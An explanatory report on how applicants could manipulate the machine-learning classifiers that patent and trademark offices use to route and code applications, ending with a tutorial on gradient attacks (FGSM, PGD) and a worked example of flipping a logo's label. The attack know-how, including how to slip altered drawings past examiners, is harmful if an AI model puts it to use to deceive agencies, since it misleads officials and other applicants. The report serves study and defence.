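# Adversarial manipulation of the algorithms governments use to classify applications

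## Classifying applications by algorithm and the risk of manipulated inputs

Public agencies use machine learning to sort the applications that people and firms file for rights, documents, permits and payments, such as patents, trademark registrations, passports and unemployment benefits. The sorting algorithm, called a classifier, assigns each input, such as an image or a text, to one of a set of categories. Officials use the category to decide who handles the application, what to compare it with and how closely to examine it. Applicants supply the text and images, so they can alter them to make the classifier assign the wrong category. Computer scientists call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example.

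Agencies turn to such tools mainly because they receive so many applications. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received 643,349 patent filings in 2018 and had 8,185 examiners to deal with them. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) surveyed 142 US federal departments and agencies and found that 45% had experimented with artificial intelligence, for tasks ranging from detecting securities fraud to suggesting codes for trademarks.

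### From input to label

A classifier works on numbers, so it receives an image as the colour values of its pixels and a text as numbers that stand for its words. Developers train the model on examples that people have labelled, adjusting its parameters until its output matches those labels as often as possible. The trained model then computes a score for each category for a new application, and a rule turns the scores into a label. If an application can have only one label, it usually gets the category with the highest score. If it can have several, as patent and trademark applications can, it gets every category whose score passes a threshold.

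Suppose a patent office sets the threshold at 0.50, and an application for a wearable heart monitor scores 0.53 for medical instruments and 0.48 for data processing. The office files it under medical instruments. If the applicant alters a drawing so that the scores move to 0.49 and 0.52, the office files the same device under data processing. An official who sees only the label cannot tell that the result was close.

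How a label is used depends on the agency. The USPTO uses subject codes to send a patent application to an art unit, a group of examiners who handle one field of technology, which helps set the scope of the search for earlier inventions. For a trademark, codes that describe the picture help the examining attorney find similar marks. A benefits agency may use a risk label to decide whether to pay a claim or investigate it. Routing means sending an application to a particular unit, official or level of scrutiny based on its label. A misdirection is a wrong routing, search or decision that results from a manipulated label.

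### Sorting and deciding

Coglianese notes in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* that machine learning can either complement human decisions in government or substitute for them. Patent and trademark classifiers complement them by sorting applications, while a human examiner still reviews the record and writes the reasons for granting or refusing. For that reason, Engstrom and colleagues thought the effect of these tools on applicants' procedural rights was "likely minimal". They also noted that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on agency procedure, does not necessarily require the Patent and Trademark Office to explain how it classified an application.

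Recital 53 of the EU AI Act likewise gives a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of a narrow procedural task that poses only limited risks. Paragraph 3 of *Article 6*, in the European Commission's text, can exempt an otherwise high-risk system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would keep this exemption narrow. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under the draft the exemption does not apply when a system is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the draft as exempting only components that are separable and strictly procedural or preparatory.

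The narrow reading fits manipulation better. Sorting affects the outcome because it determines what the official sees. An examiner who never sees the closest earlier invention cannot cite it, however carefully she reads the application. Art units also differ in how often they grant patents. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Engstrom and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated prediction even when it is mistaken, and they expect that examiners with rigid quotas may not spend extra effort second-guessing a machine's results.

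In a 2016 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, 75% of patent examiners said they had come across misclassified applications, but such a survey can't show how many they missed. An accidental error can hurt an applicant as easily as help, and an applicant who is hurt has a reason to complain. But someone who successfully manipulates a label benefits from the error and will keep quiet about it.

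### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of its terms are relevant here.

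- Evasion is manipulation of the input to a finished model. The attacker changes an image or a text so that it still resembles the original but receives a different label, often one of the attacker's choosing.
- Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker.
- Model extraction is an attempt to learn how a model works inside, typically by submitting inputs and studying the outputs.

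The discussion below focuses mainly on evasion, because it requires only control over the contents of one application, which every applicant already has. The idea is older than modern image recognition. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could use evasion to defeat simple spam filters.

Poisoning is harder for an applicant but conceivable. The contractor that classifies US patent applications trains its model on labels from human experts, who continue to label old and new applications as the classification scheme changes, so a new filing can later become a training example. But one applicant's filings are a tiny share of the total, and the experts choose the labels. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller imagines a fraud ring that files carefully designed claims for two years to corrupt the model that a state unemployment agency will later train on them. She names no agency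 where this has happened.

Extraction matters mostly because it helps applicants prepare for evasion, since anyone with a working copy of the agency's model can test inputs on it first. Miller points out that agencies often have to tell people why they refused a claim, and each explanation can reveal something about the model.

### What the applicant wants, knows, can change and risks

A threat model describes the attacker a defence has to withstand. For an agency, it answers four questions about the applicant.

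**What does the applicant want?** Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries With Incentives* that real opponents want particular errors, whereas research on attacks usually assumes that they gain from any error. An online seller, for example, would like a product to look more expensive, never cheaper. The researchers describe an opponent with a table of payoffs showing which wrong categories benefit the opponent for each true category. They then attacked an image classifier that they had hardened by training it on manipulated pictures. With ten categories, its accuracy was 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any wrong answer. It averaged 58.5% when only three wrong answers per category were useful to the opponent, and 69.9% when only one was.

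An applicant who wants one specific art unit is like the opponent with a single useful target, which is slightly better for the agency, though it is unclear how far the figures apply to a patent scheme with more than 250,000 codes. A trademark applicant who wants to keep an earlier, similar mark out of the examiner's search is closer to the worst case, because almost any wrong code might work.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none, beyond perhaps the chance to submit inputs and see results. Podimata (2025) observes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that people who adapt to an algorithm seldom know the full rule, so white-box tests are useful mainly for showing the worst case. An applicant may also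 have partial knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues found that the company behind the USPTO's classification tool also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its work for the office to them. They showed that the company was in a position to pass on information about the model, but not that it had done so.

Attackers can also learn about a system by submitting applications to it. Fraud investigators told Miller about networks that submit hundreds of scripted benefit applications and adjust them when one approach fails. Patent applicants have less room to experiment because they pay a fee for each filing.

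An applicant can change only the application, and only within limits. The drawings must still show the invention, and a photograph must still pass for the person. Within those limits, crude changes can be enough. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal change. The sample excludes attacks that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have passed them to analysts.

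Government systems have already faced crude attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face verification used by several US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure covers attempts the company detected, so it is a poor guide to how many succeeded. Some did succeed. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driver's licences through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

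Patent applicants in the United States owe the patent office a duty of disclosure, candour and good faith, and they can lose the whole patent in later litigation if they breach it. Trademark applicants declare under oath that, as far as they know, nobody else has the right to use a confusingly similar mark. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the people who wrote these duties were thinking of applicants who manipulate a classifier, so it is unclear how much legal risk those applicants face.

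The four answers fit into one expression, which Podimata uses to summarise much of the research on people who adapt to algorithms:

u(x, x̂; f) = val(x̂; f) − cost(x, x̂)

Let x be the applicant's true features, x̂ the features submitted and f the agency's classifier. Researchers usually assume that the applicant picks the x̂ that maximizes their gain u, which is the value of the resulting label minus the cost of the change. They often base this cost on the distance between x and x̂, so that a bigger change costs more. For someone dealing with a public authority, the likelihood of getting caught and the penalty probably matter more than distance. A change too small for officials to notice keeps both the distance and the risk of getting caught low.

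### From honest adaptation to adversarial perturbation

Most applicants who adjust their applications to an agency's criteria are doing what the agency hopes, but it is difficult to say when adjustment becomes gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as a deliberate change that alters the algorithm's estimate without altering the quality it is meant to estimate. Their example is a health score based on food purchases and an activity tracker. Someone who starts to exercise and eat well raises the score and becomes healthier, while someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to the dog raises only the score. Podimata makes the same distinction in statistical terms, between causal features, which change the real quality when they change, and proxy features, which do not.

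The ways applicants adapt to a classification system fall on a scale. Honest adaptation to published criteria is at one end, as when an inventor reads the rules and adds a missing explanation, which makes the application better. Gaming comes next, as when a patent attorney picks words that will steer the application to a more lenient art unit. The invention hasn't changed, but every word may be true, and an examiner can read the words and disagree with the classification. Adversarial perturbation is at the far end. The applicant changes something, such as an image in the application, only to affect the model's output. The change is usually too small for people to notice, so a human reviewer sees the same picture and has nothing to disagree with.

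The scale does not measure blame. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral word and think nearly everyone does it. The man with the wigs committed a cruder deception than someone who adds noise to a drawing, and very likely a worse one. A perturbed drawing may contain no false statement, which is partly why it is hard to handle under rules that lawyers built around candour.

Two research fields grew up at different points on this scale. Strategic classification comes from economics and studies people who change their features to get a better decision, such as students who pay for test preparation. Adversarial machine learning comes from computer security. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik argues that the two share a mathematical core. In both, someone with features x looks for a change δ that makes the classifier's output f(x + δ) the desired label, with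 a cost c(δ) within a budget ε. The fields differ in motive and in how they usually define the cost, and Vorobeychik attributes the second difference largely to mathematical convenience.

A strategic applicant, unlike a saboteur, does not gain from every error. Vorobeychik does not think this justifies keeping the two fields apart, since methods built for saboteurs have also worked against other opponents. Later results from Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the difference still matters in practice, because the same classifier held up much better against opponents with narrow aims. An agency can therefore use the security researchers' methods, but it will misjudge its exposure if it also assumes that applicants gain from every error.

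Legal scholars came to the problem later than computer scientists. In 2018, Bambauer and Zarsky believed theirs was the first work to give sustained attention to gaming in all its forms, and complained that the legal literature had mostly treated people as passively accepting whatever score they got. Two years later, Engstrom and colleagues raised the question for federal agencies in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure. They worried that well-funded applicants would be the ones able to exploit these systems. For example, they suggested that a patent applicant could add random noise to the images in an application so that it goes to a friendlier unit, but they cited no case of anyone doing this.

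## How patent and trademark offices sort applications, and what a wrong label changes

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that noise in a drawing could send a patent application to a friendlier unit. Whether it could depends on which parts of the application the classifier processes and what officials do with the label. These differ between patents and trademarks, although in the United States the same office handles both.

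### How a patent application gets its labels

In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the USPTO (2026) expected 630,000 patent applications, excluding those for designs. After a security review, a contractor classifies the applications by subject. For utility patents, which protect how an invention works, the contractor uses the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). The USPTO and the European Patent Office (EPO) agreed to create the CPC in 2010.

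The CPC is a tree, and its codes, called symbols, get longer as the subject gets narrower. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) illustrates this with an ice cream maker. Section A covers human necessities, class A23 treating foods, subclass A23G preparing ice cream, and group A23G 9/00 mixing it. Subgroup A23G 9/086 covers machines that make ice cream in batches in a rotating container with a cooling medium inside. A single application can have dozens of symbols.

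An application's claims, a numbered list at the end, define what the applicant wants to protect. Some symbols describe other material in the application, so the office marks a symbol with C* (C-star) if it covers at least one thing in the claims. Every application must have at least one C*, and only symbols with a C* count for routing. Tricking a classifier into adding a false symbol can therefore affect routing only if that symbol also gets a C*.

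According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023), two contractors shared the initial classification of patent applications at the time of the audit and had up to 29 days for each one. Engstrom and colleagues describe a single contractor, whose experts work with a model that takes the written description of the invention, the claims and the drawings as inputs.

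The office also built its own tool, which uses natural language processing to analyse text, according to the Office of Inspector General. The office wanted it to choose the symbols and add the C* marks, but put only the C* step into use because the tool performed poorly and was hard to maintain. In October 2022 it hired an outside company to improve symbol selection, but it had not released the result by August 2024. In a June 2025 presentation, the USPTO (2025) listed automatic CPC classification among its current tools. This could refer to the new version or to the old C* step.

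### Matching the application to an examiner

Until 2020, the USPTO routed applications using the United States Patent Classification (USPC). According to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *USPTO's New Process for Docketing Patent Applications to Examiners* (2022), a law firm's presentation for people who draft applications, the old process used one classification symbol, taken from the most comprehensive claim, and a supervisor gave the application to an examiner. In the new process, software assigns the application, typically using several symbols.

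The USPTO began the new process in October 2020 because it wanted to stop running two classification schemes side by side, according to its *CPC Routing and Application Initiatives*. The software compares the C* symbols on an application with each examiner's portfolio, the subjects she usually handles. It then weighs other factors, including the examiner's current caseload, the backlog in the field, and whether the application continues an earlier one. The office lists these factors in the chapter *Routing and Docketing of Applications* of its manual for examiners.

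An applicant who wants a particular unit can influence only part of how applications are assigned. A false classification symbol may make a lenient examiner a better match, but if her docket is full that week, the application goes to a colleague. Supervisors can also assign applications themselves when an examiner runs short of work.

Some examiners complained that the software sent them applications they were not qualified to examine, and that disputing the labels took too much time. In August 2022 the patent office paused the change and went back to using USPC symbols for routing. A year later, the Office of Inspector General found that the patent office had no timeline or strategy for returning to the CPC. The auditors estimated the cost of continuing to buy USPC labels up to February 2027.

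Official documents give conflicting evidence about which scheme the USPTO uses to route applications in 2026. The manual still describes automated CPC routing on a page last modified in March 2026, but that passage dates from July 2022, just before the pause. The Office of Inspector General wrote in April 2025 that the USPTO uses C* symbols for routing, which suggests that CPC routing had resumed, unless the auditors were describing the tool's purpose and not current practice. In its 2027 budget request, the USPTO confirmed only that a contractor still does the initial classification.

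An applicant needs only one wrong symbol to misdirect an application if a single USPC symbol decides the route, but a supervisor may look at the application before assigning it. If several CPC symbols decide the route, the applicant may have to change more than one, but nobody has to look at the application until it reaches an examiner.

### What the label decides

The label helps determine both which examiner gets an application and how much time the examiner has to review it. The office based examination times on the CPC when it changed its routing. Drew Hirshfeld, then the commissioner for patents, said in Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* that the office had tried to make the time "somewhat tailored to the exact application". Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to Engstrom and colleagues. A label from a field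 with a smaller time allowance would leave the examiner less time to look for prior art, the earlier patents and publications that can show an invention is not new.

A wrong symbol can also direct the search for prior art to the wrong part of the collection, and some software now relies on the symbol too. In a pilot that began in October 2025, the USPTO searches for prior art automatically before examination starts and sends the applicant up to ten documents. The search uses the application's CPC classification along with its text, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda*. By 16 April 2026, the office had granted requests for only 76 of the pilot's 3,200 places.

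A wrong label can also affect other people's applications. If no one corrects the error, later examiners who search the right category will not find the misfiled patent there and may grant someone else a patent on the same idea. Examiners are supposed to correct classification errors before a patent is granted, which limits this risk but does not help with an application that has already gone to the wrong examiner.

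### When an examiner disputes the label

An examiner who thinks a C* mark is wrong can file a form listing the marks she wants to add or remove, with a reason for each. A supervisor decides, sometimes after asking an examiner with extra training in classification. If the supervisor agrees, the software may send the application to another examiner, but only before the first examiner issues her first full response on whether the invention deserves a patent. After that response, the office generally does not remove a C* mark.

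This is the main human check on a manipulated label, and it depends on the examiner noticing something. She is probably more likely to notice the further the application is from her field. An expert on ice cream machines who receives an application for a heart monitor has good reason to object, because she would have to learn a new field to examine it. An examiner who handles data processing for medical devices may find it a little unusual but examine it anyway. Manipulation is therefore most likely to go uncorrected when it moves an application to a neighbouring field. Examiners may also not know that AI helped choose the label. In a survey by the Office of Inspector General, only 56% of respondents knew that the patent office used AI to apply C* marks, though only about a fifth of examiners completed the survey.

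To study how the challenges worked in practice, the Office of Inspector General also reviewed 87,384 disputed items, each a request to change a symbol or a mark. Examiners had given no explanation for 8,580 of them, and supervisors had turned down 5,899 without giving a reason. The results do not describe the whole office, because the auditors chose groups of examiners with many challenges, but they do show that supervisors often had little information for deciding whether a label was right.

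The auditors found 17 applications whose classification had been challenged more than four times. On average, 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last. Officials removed classification symbols and put them back, and some applications went back to an examiner who had already had them. In 2022 the office ruled that a senior classification expert must decide any fourth challenge, after which nobody can file another. If trained officials can disagree for a year about where an application belongs, it will often be hard to show that a label is wrong, let alone that someone caused the error on purpose.

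### Trademarks and Class ACT

Trademark applications follow a different process, which uses design search codes to describe the picture in each application. The office has more than 4,000 of these codes. Engstrom and colleagues use the Puma sportswear logo as an example. Its code is in the category for animals, in the division that includes cats, dogs and wolves, and in the section for "Tigers and other large cats".

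Employees used to assign these codes by hand. The examining attorney could then add or delete codes, and the applicant and the public could suggest changes. As filings grew, the coding came to take about five months. On 19 March 2026 the USPTO (2026) released an AI tool, the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool (Class ACT), which assigns design search codes. It also assigns an international class, a category of goods or services, to applications that lack one, and generates pseudo marks, which are extra spellings that make an oddly spelled name easier to find. For example, a cleaning firm called KWIK KLEEN might get the pseudo mark QUICK CLEAN.

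The USPTO's Class ACT tool had processed more than 67,000 filings by the time of a webinar on 29 April, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026). The USPTO's *Head of the class*, an article from after 1 July, gives a figure of 250,000. In a March presentation, the USPTO (2026) also said it had begun indexing sound and motion marks with design search codes in February.

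In its announcement of Class ACT, the USPTO said that its staff still review the information and that examining attorneys and the public can use it "almost instantly", but didn't make clear which happens first. IPWatchdog reports that examining attorneys review the output before it takes effect. But the office also says the tool immediately made waiting applications searchable, so at least some codes probably influence searches before anyone checks them. The office called the tool's accuracy high but gave no figure.

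Class ACT almost certainly reads images, since it codes pictures and a later addition drafts a description of the mark and its colours for the applicant. An earlier experimental version also read images, using a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. Engstrom and colleagues report that the office's early trademark tools performed below expectations. Some codes had far more training examples than others, and the tools had trouble with text inside images, among other problems.

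Suppose an imitator files a logo with a leaping puma, altered so that the tool codes it as a mountain range. The examining attorney can see the puma, so the wrong code does little harm if she chooses her own search codes. If she relies on the tool's codes, she will search marks coded as mountains and may miss the earlier mark that the logo imitates.

The wrong code also affects everyone else who searches. Owners of existing marks look for new filings that resemble theirs so that they can object before registration, and an owner who searches for large cats would not find this one. Examining attorneys who review later applications could miss it too. The office might then register similar marks, which would make the imitator's mark less valuable. Hiding a logo from searches therefore suits someone who wants to avoid an objection much better than someone who is building a brand.

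Hiding a mark completely is also difficult. If the logo includes a name, a word search will find it whatever code the picture has. A picture with several elements has several codes, and the applicant would have to get every code likely to reveal the mark wrong. Since April 2026, people have also been able to search registered marks by uploading an image instead of using codes.

### The same symbols at the European Patent Office

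The EPO also uses the CPC, and its public *AI-based CPC text categoriser* suggests symbols for any text a user supplies, with an optional confidence level for each. This is a second example of an office classifying patents from their text and not their drawings. However, the EPO presents the tool as a search aid, so it isn't evidence of how the EPO sends applications to its own examiners.

The two offices also share the resulting labels. According to the EPO's *CPC update* (2026), the scheme covered 115.5 million documents on 1 February 2026, and 24 offices were sending in data. The EPO combines its own labels with those of other offices and copies symbols across a patent family, the group of applications that cover the same invention in different countries. A wrong American label could therefore mislead an examiner in Munich. However, when an applicant files in both places, the second office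 can classify the invention itself and may expose the mistake, a check that someone who files only in the United States avoids.

### Could noise in a drawing divert a patent application?

Engstrom and colleagues took the idea of the noisy drawing from laboratory research in which noise fooled leading image classifiers. It can work on a patent application only if a model uses the drawings to choose the label. The office's own CPC tool analyses text, so the attack would not work on it. It might work on the contractor's classifier, since Engstrom and colleagues list drawings among its inputs. But they described the contractor's method from the outside and with some caution, and nobody has published how much weight the drawings get. They probably get little, because a patent application describes its subject at length in words, and a picture would add little to a written description of, for example,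 a rotating container for freezing cream.

Even if the drawings do matter and the noise works, the contractor's human experts may still correct the symbol. If they don't, the symbol needs a C* before it counts for routing, and the office's tool assigns the C* based on the text. A symbol supported only by the altered drawing should not get one, because nothing in the claims matches it. The applicant might do better by making the classifier drop a correct symbol, so that another symbol with some support in the claims determines the route. That would be harder to catch at the C* step, because the tool marks symbols already on the application.

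CPC symbols do not apply to design patents, which protect appearance and consist mostly of drawings. The USPTO sends all design applications to one technology centre, where a supervisor normally assigns them. Manipulation could instead affect the search that follows. In its 2027 budget request, the USPTO describes an AI tool that lets design examiners search more than 80 registers around the world with an image. An altered drawing might make that tool miss a similar earlier design, though the examiner can always search with another image.

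The illustration is possible in principle but poorly matches how the patent office is known to work. The clearest case of a model that classifies applications by their images is in trademarks, where there are no lenient units to steer an application toward, and the applicant gains when other people fail to find the application.

### What an applicant could gain

Even if a patent applicant can change a label, the change may not be worth much. A simple estimate multiplies the chance that the label flips, the chance that the wrong label survives review, and the difference in grant rates between the two units. Suppose these are 60%, 70% and 40 percentage points:

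0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168

If the correct unit grants 40% of applications and a more lenient one grants 80%, the applicant's chance of a patent rises from 40% to about 57%. These numbers are invented for illustration, because Engstrom and colleagues do not say how much grant rates differ between units.

The estimated gain is a product, so a low value for any factor reduces it. If reviewers caught 60% of wrong labels instead of 30%, the gain would fall from 17 points to about 10. The factors also depend on one another. A distant unit may have a very different grant rate, but its examiners are more likely to send the application back.

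The bigger problem is the difference in grant rates. Units receive different inventions, so a unit's high grant rate can come from lenient examiners or from better applications. Only leniency helps someone who moves an application to that unit. In this invented example, each unit receives 60 applications, some strong and some weak.

| | Strict unit | Lenient unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applications granted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
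| Weak applications granted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All applications granted | 24 of 60 (40%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

The averages differ by 40 points, but moving a given application from the strict unit to the lenient one improves its chances by only 10 points, whether it is strong or weak. The other 30 points come from differences in the applications each unit receives. Using the 10-point difference, the gain is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to compare similar applications that went to different units for reasons unrelated to their quality.

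The estimate also leaves out some drawbacks. A disputed label can delay an application, in rare cases by more than a year. A patent from the wrong examiner may also be worth less, because she is more likely to have missed the closest earlier invention. A competitor with money at stake could later find that invention and use it to have the patent cancelled. An applicant who only needs a patent to show investors might accept that risk, but one who expects to defend it in court probably shouldn't.

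### Ordinary errors

Wrong labels are common even without manipulation. The office allowed its two classification contractors an error rate of up to 10%. The Office of Inspector General found that their average error rates for CPC classification from March 2021 to December 2022 were 19% and 27%. By the end of that period, both were close to 30%. The office accepted the work anyway because rejecting it would have delayed examination.

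These figures do not mean that a fifth or a quarter of applications went to the wrong examiner, because the office counts several kinds of error and, with dozens of symbols on some applications, many mistakes would not change which examiner receives the application. But the figures make the contractors' human experts look like a weaker barrier to manipulation, since they missed so many errors when nobody was trying to deceive them.

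Errors this common also make manipulated labels harder to notice. If 190 of 1,000 applications had ordinary labeling errors and ten applicants manipulated the labels on ten others, the error rate would rise from 19% to 20%. The two contractors' error rates already differed by eight points, so a one-point change wouldn't make anyone suspect an attack. An examiner who came across one of the ten would most likely blame the contractor, fix or challenge the label, and move on.

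Ordinary errors are a far larger problem for the patent system as a whole than manipulation, because they are known to be very numerous and the manipulated drawing is still hypothetical.

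## How a small change to an image alters a classifier's answer

Researchers have been altering images to change classifiers' answers in laboratory experiments since 2013. Most of the attacks below are white-box attacks, which are the easiest to explain but require more knowledge of the model than an applicant usually has.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Greyscale files usually record each pixel as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white, and developers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The smallest change such a file can record is then 1/255, or about 0.4% of the range.

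Much of the research concerns convolutional neural networks, the type of classifier the trademark office used in its early experiments. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) explains that the first layers extract features from the image and reduce its size, and the last layers combine those features. The network then outputs a probability for each category, and the probabilities add up to 1.

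Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, gave a network called ResNet-101 a photograph of a tiger shark. It assigned a probability of 0.58 to tiger shark, 0.20 to electric ray and 0.10 to great white shark. For a photograph of a goldfish, it assigned 0.9996 to goldfish and 0.0002 to tench, the second most likely label. Networks usually compute these probabilities from raw scores using exponentials, so the gap between two raw scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The gap between the top two labels was about 1.1 for the tiger shark and 8.5 for the goldfish. An attacker has to close that gap, so the goldfish is the harder target, although high confidence does not make an image safe.

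Training relies on a loss function, L, which measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category, which is 0.55 for the shark and 0.0004 for the goldfish. Developers calculate how much the loss would change if they raised each of the model's parameters slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, which developers use to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.

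An attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead. For each pixel, the gradient's sign shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how strongly a small change to the pixel would affect the loss. One backward pass through the network calculates the gradient for every pixel, and standard machine-learning software already includes this calculation.

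### The attack as an optimisation

The attacker looks for the most damaging change within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The perturbation δ has one number for each pixel, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. The perturbed image must also be valid, so every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1.

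Machado and colleagues list several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 measure counts the pixels that changed. Most of the experiments below use L∞. With a limit of ε = 2/255, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than two of the 255 steps.

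This attack is untargeted, because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t). An untargeted attack may be enough to hide a logo from searches, but sending an application to a particular art unit requires a targeted one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

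δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method uses only its sign, so each pixel becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can move some pixels in the wrong direction.

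Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how thoroughly projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for harmful changes to an image. The researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not find changes that produced a much higher loss, though they could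 not rule out rare exceptions.

### Computed changes and random noise

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 greyscale pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. It labels a logo as a large cat if the score is positive and as a mountain if the score is negative. A picture of a puma scores +0.50, and the attacker sets ε at 2/255, or about 0.0078.

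The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by a tiny amount, but they all push in the same direction:

10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

The score falls from +0.50 to −0.28, and the classifier's answer changes from "puma" to "mountain", although no pixel has changed by as much as 1% of the range from black to white.

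Now suppose the applicant tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it by the same amount. About half the changes lower the score and half raise it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical change that remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0078

Random noise typically shifts the score a hundredth as much as the computed change does, so the score stays close to +0.50. Flipping the label would take a shift about 64 times the typical size, which in practice never happens with random noise. For the typical shift to reach 0.50, the applicant would have to change every pixel by half the range from black to white, which would ruin the picture.

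An attacker has to compute the perturbation that fools an image classifier, so it isn't random, though it may look like static. People often call it "random noise," as Engstrom and colleagues did when they discussed patent drawings.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made computed changes to images of handwritten digits. The changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black to white is 1, and the network got every digit wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right.

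A classifier can also give a confident wrong answer when the whole image is random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 such images, and a network trained on digits assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of them. This would not help an applicant, because an official would notice static in place of a drawing.

The puma calculation assumes that every pixel can get brighter or darker, but in a purely black-and-white line drawing, white pixels can't get brighter and black pixels can't get darker. If this blocks half the useful changes, the score falls by only 0.39, to +0.11, and the classifier still labels the drawing a cat. With ε at 3/255, the score would fall by 0.59, which is enough to change the label. Line drawings may therefore be somewhat harder to attack than photographs, and converting the file to pure black and white could erase the change.

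### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, rather than fixing a limit on the change and maximising the loss. They tried this on handwritten digits, photographs from the large ImageNet collection and frames from YouTube videos, and found an adversarial example for every image they tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps.

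The experiment showed that even an accurate network can misclassify an image nearly identical to one it classifies correctly. Researchers had generally assumed otherwise. One network that misclassified only 1.54% of new digits got every digit in its training set wrong after an average distortion of 0.065.

Their search was slow. The FGSM is much faster because it needs only one gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a case close to the puma example, a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A more powerful network that recognises all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 would be very visible in a photograph, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the original images are almost pure black and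 white.

Mądry and colleagues found much the same with a convolutional network, whose accuracy on digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM with ε at 0.3. They then trained networks on attacked images to make them more resistant. Tests of these networks show that a one-step attack can make a classifier look safer than it is. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one of the networks classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same limit of 8/255.

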